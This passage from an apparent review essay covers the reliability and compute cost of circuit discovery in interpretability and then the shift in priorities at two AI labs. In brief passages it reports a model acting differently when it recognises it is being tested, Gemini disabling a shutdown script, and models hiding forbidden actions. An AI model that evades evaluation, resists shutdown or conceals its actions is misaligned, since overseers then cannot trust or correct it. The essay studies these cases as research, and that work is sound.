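*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the edges that most searches select. This filters out noise well, but it can also drop edges that matter when the model has redundant ones. Suppose a behaviour needs only one of two edges, and each appears in half of the searches. A rule that requires 60% drops both, so the combined circuit fails even though every search found a working circuit. The combined circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness test. Méloux's team also suggest penalising edges whose scores vary a lot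 between prompts, but this could remove an edge that the model needs for only one sentence template.

### Hypothesis tests for a finished circuit

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed formal tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test assumes that the circuit has an ideal property, and rejects that assumption if it would make the observed data very unlikely.

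- For faithfulness, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score better on a random prompt.
- For completeness, the researcher disables the circuit and scores what remains of the model. These scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores, because any relationship suggests that part of the mechanism lies outside the circuit.
- For minimality, the researcher removes each edge in turn and compares the effect with that of removing a surplus edge, taken from a random path added to the circuit. An edge that matters no more than the surplus ones does not belong.

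The team tested six published circuits. Two came from models compiled from known programs and met the ideal criteria. The other four, for IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and induction, came from trained transformers and met the criteria to varying degrees. The team also offered less strict tests that only check whether a circuit performs better than random ones.

Passing an ideal test means that the test found no flaw, so a small sample makes passing easier. If the circuit scores better than the model on 8 of 10 prompts, the faithfulness test does not reject it at the usual 5% level, because a fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided 11% of the time. If it scores better on 80 of 100, the test rejects it decisively. The test also ignores the size of the gap, because it compares only which of the two scores better. A circuit that is far too strong on half of the prompts and far too weak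 on the other half would pass.

As Méloux and colleagues point out, these tests take the circuit as fixed. They can't show whether another sample of prompts would have led to a different circuit, which might pass equally well.

### Guarantees instead of samples

Two papers from 2026 try to prove properties of circuits rather than estimate them.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses neural-network verification, in which software calculates limits on every value inside a network as the input varies over a region. The region might contain every image whose pixels differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount. If the limits show that the circuit's output stays close enough to the full model's, the two agree on every input in the region, including untested ones. The paper provides similar guarantees for ranges of patched values and for several definitions of minimality.

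The experiments used vision models that existing verifiers can handle, which are far smaller than current language models. The calculated limits tend to widen with every layer, so in a deep network they can become too loose to prove anything. Text is also harder because there is no natural way to define a small change to a sentence. A small change to the token vectors usually doesn't correspond to any words, and replacing a single name can be a large change.

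*Certified Circuits* guarantees something else, that a component's place in the circuit would survive small edits to the dataset. It runs an existing discovery method on many random subsamples and lets them vote on each component. To see why this can give a guarantee, suppose each subsample includes every prompt with a probability of 10% (an invented figure). Replacing one prompt then affects at most 10% of the subsamples, and replacing three affects at most

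1 − 0.9³ = 27%

An edge that wins 80% of the votes would keep its majority after any three replacements, with at least 53%. An edge with 60% might lose its majority, so the method leaves such edges undecided. The vote shares are estimated from a limited number of subsamples, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

The paper tested this on image classifiers too, but voting uses only the discovery method's output, so it could in principle be applied to language models. The certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a gradient method misses a saturated edge in every subsample, the edge's exclusion would receive a perfect certificate. Kramár's team addressed that separate problem by calculating a bound for components missed by AtP*.

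### What 2,000 circuits cost

Suppose a researcher wants 100 resamples, five thresholds and four replacement values. That makes

100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 circuits

How much computation this takes depends mainly on whether the method scores each prompt separately. If it does, as EAP and EAP-IG do, the researcher can store the scores and reuse them. A bootstrap resample only changes how many times each prompt occurs, so its average scores are weighted averages of the stored ones. With 200 prompts and four replacement values, the scores take up about 100 megabytes for GPT-2 small and about 5 gigabytes for Llama-3-8B. Recalculating the averages for all 100 resamples in GPT-2 small takes about as much arithmetic as running the model once on a 20-token prompt. Changing the threshold only requires applying the new one to the same scores.

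(If the replacement value is a mean over the same prompts, resampling changes that mean as well. Calculating it from a separate set of prompts avoids the problem.)

ACDC and mask learning have to start again for every combination because neither scores edges independently. The following estimates use the times that Bhaskar's team measured for 200 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small on one H100 GPU, and assume that EAP-IG takes five times as long as EAP.

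| Method | Searches | Time per search | Total on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 | 21 seconds | 84 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 4 | 105 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Edge Pruning | 2,000 | 46 minutes | 64 days |
| ACDC | 2,000 | 5.2 hours | 433 days |

ACDC's total would be somewhat lower if some of the thresholds were high, because it tests fewer edges at high thresholds. For Edge Pruning, "threshold" here means a target size.

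Researchers also have to test the circuits each method finds. Testing 2,000 circuits on 200 new prompts takes 400,000 runs, or about three hours at the speed implied by EAP's time. For EAP-IG, testing therefore takes about 25 times as long as scoring. Researchers can shorten the testing by using only a random tenth of the circuits, which is enough to estimate the average faithfulness of all 2,000.

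Other methods fall between these extremes. Exact patching also produces separate scores for each prompt, so a researcher can run one large sweep per replacement value and then resample the prompts without repeating it. Learned rankings such as Matryoshka Attribution cover every circuit size in one run, which reduces 2,000 searches to 400.

Retraining takes a prohibitive amount of compute in large models. One Edge Pruning run on CodeLlama-13B took about 1,120 GPU-hours, so 2,000 runs would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, or about 256 years on one GPU.

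A less thorough design takes much less compute. The researcher can resample 100 times at the main settings and run the other 19 combinations of threshold and replacement value once each, on the original prompts. These 119 searches would take Edge Pruning about four days and ACDC about 26. The researcher can then compare the differences between settings with the spread among the resampled circuits, to see whether changing the setting makes more difference than changing the prompts. This design can't detect whether the circuits found at some of the other settings are more sensitive to the prompts.

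### One study's bill

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a careful study, used about 736 GPU-hours for its experiments, of which about 289 (39%) went to threshold sweeps. The remaining 447 hours allow at most about six GPU-hours, on average, for each of the 75 main circuits.

Three searches per condition is far below the 100 resamples that Méloux's team recommends. At six hours each, 100 searches for each of the five conditions in each of the five models would take about 15,000 GPU-hours, excluding threshold sweeps. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the cost would rise from about $1,500 to about $30,000 for one task in models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

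The extra searches probably wouldn't have been the best use of the money. They would have given a more precise estimate of how much the circuits overlap, but the study's main conclusion depends on whether circuits from one frequency band work on another. Testing a circuit on new inputs takes far less compute than finding it, so when a method needs a lot of compute, a few repeated searches and many transfer tests may be more informative than 100 searches. With stored scores, there is little reason not to run both the 100 searches and the transfer tests.

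### Two laboratories change their priorities

Whether any of this is worth the compute depends on what circuits are useful for. Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from the goal circuit discovery originally served.

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team explained in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. It now works on problems that it considers critical to making artificial general intelligence go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks that track a larger goal. The team gave three reasons for changing then:

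- More capable models have brought new questions within reach of experiments.
- Progress in ambitious interpretability, both their own and other people's, had disappointed them.
- Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments, autonomous action and long chains of reasoning.

None of these is about unstable circuits or the compute needed to find them. The team's main example of slow progress is its work on sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda recalled learning little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make the autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations more accurately. The team learned more once it asked what the autoencoders were useful for. They were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler tools did better when the researcher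 already knew which concept to look for.

The team also describes a success that did not require finding a circuit. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. According to Nanda, they had found that direction by comparing activations on two kinds of prompt.

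One of the team's case studies investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Methods that examine the model's internals required substantial resources, so the researchers first read its written reasoning. They found that two conflicting instructions had confused the model, and it always complied once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority. The researchers therefore didn't need to examine its internals.

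*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* excludes GPT-2 small and other tiny models from its list of reliably useful settings, because it is too easy to study quirks that do not carry over to frontier models. Projects on such models therefore need a stronger justification, and this applies to most of the experiments described so far. By that standard, even perfect stability would not be enough to show that an IOI circuit matters.

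Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

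Two of the reasons concern what other methods can't show. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much more than its predecessors. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so investigators need to be able to establish why. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain. The stated reasons again don't include sensitivity to settings or the compute that circuit discovery requires.

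The new priorities change which claims need to be robust. A steering vector only has to work, but an investigator who tells the public what caused a model to attack a computer system is making a causal claim about the model's internals. If a different sample of prompts would change that conclusion, the explanation could mislead people about how to prevent similar incidents.

### The case for continuing

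The Google DeepMind team's argument is about where one more researcher would do the most good. The team does not want ambitious work to stop. It agrees that part of the field should pursue basic science, and it cannot rule out that the larger goals are achievable with more time.

Some critics think this still undervalues basic science. One commenter on the post argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin choosing only projects expected to be useful within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, targeted improvements. According to the post, undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but researchers will probably do too much of it because they enjoy it.

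*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the new approach measures success. Proxy tasks compare interpretability methods, which have the extra burden of looking inside the model, with methods that don't. Work then survives by beating those baselines, even if it doesn't explain the model. This is a fair concern about tasks where only performance counts. It applies less to tasks that test understanding, such as finding a goal that another team has hidden in a model, which Google DeepMind's team also accepts as a proxy task.

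Cammarata argues, more optimistically, that the units themselves are easier to understand than researchers believed, and so favours studying a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at scale. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of this view. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention the name. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

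They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. So circuits made of readable units may still be large, with many edges near any threshold. Neither essay measures whether repeating a search through neurons returns the same circuit.

Google DeepMind's team accepts falsifiable predictions as one kind of evidence that could justify the resources spent on finding a circuit. Wang's team met this standard in a small way when they used the IOI circuit to write passages that made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name far more often. A comparable test for a current model would be whether its circuit predicts failures that researchers could not have found with fewer resources by reading the model's output or trying other prompts.
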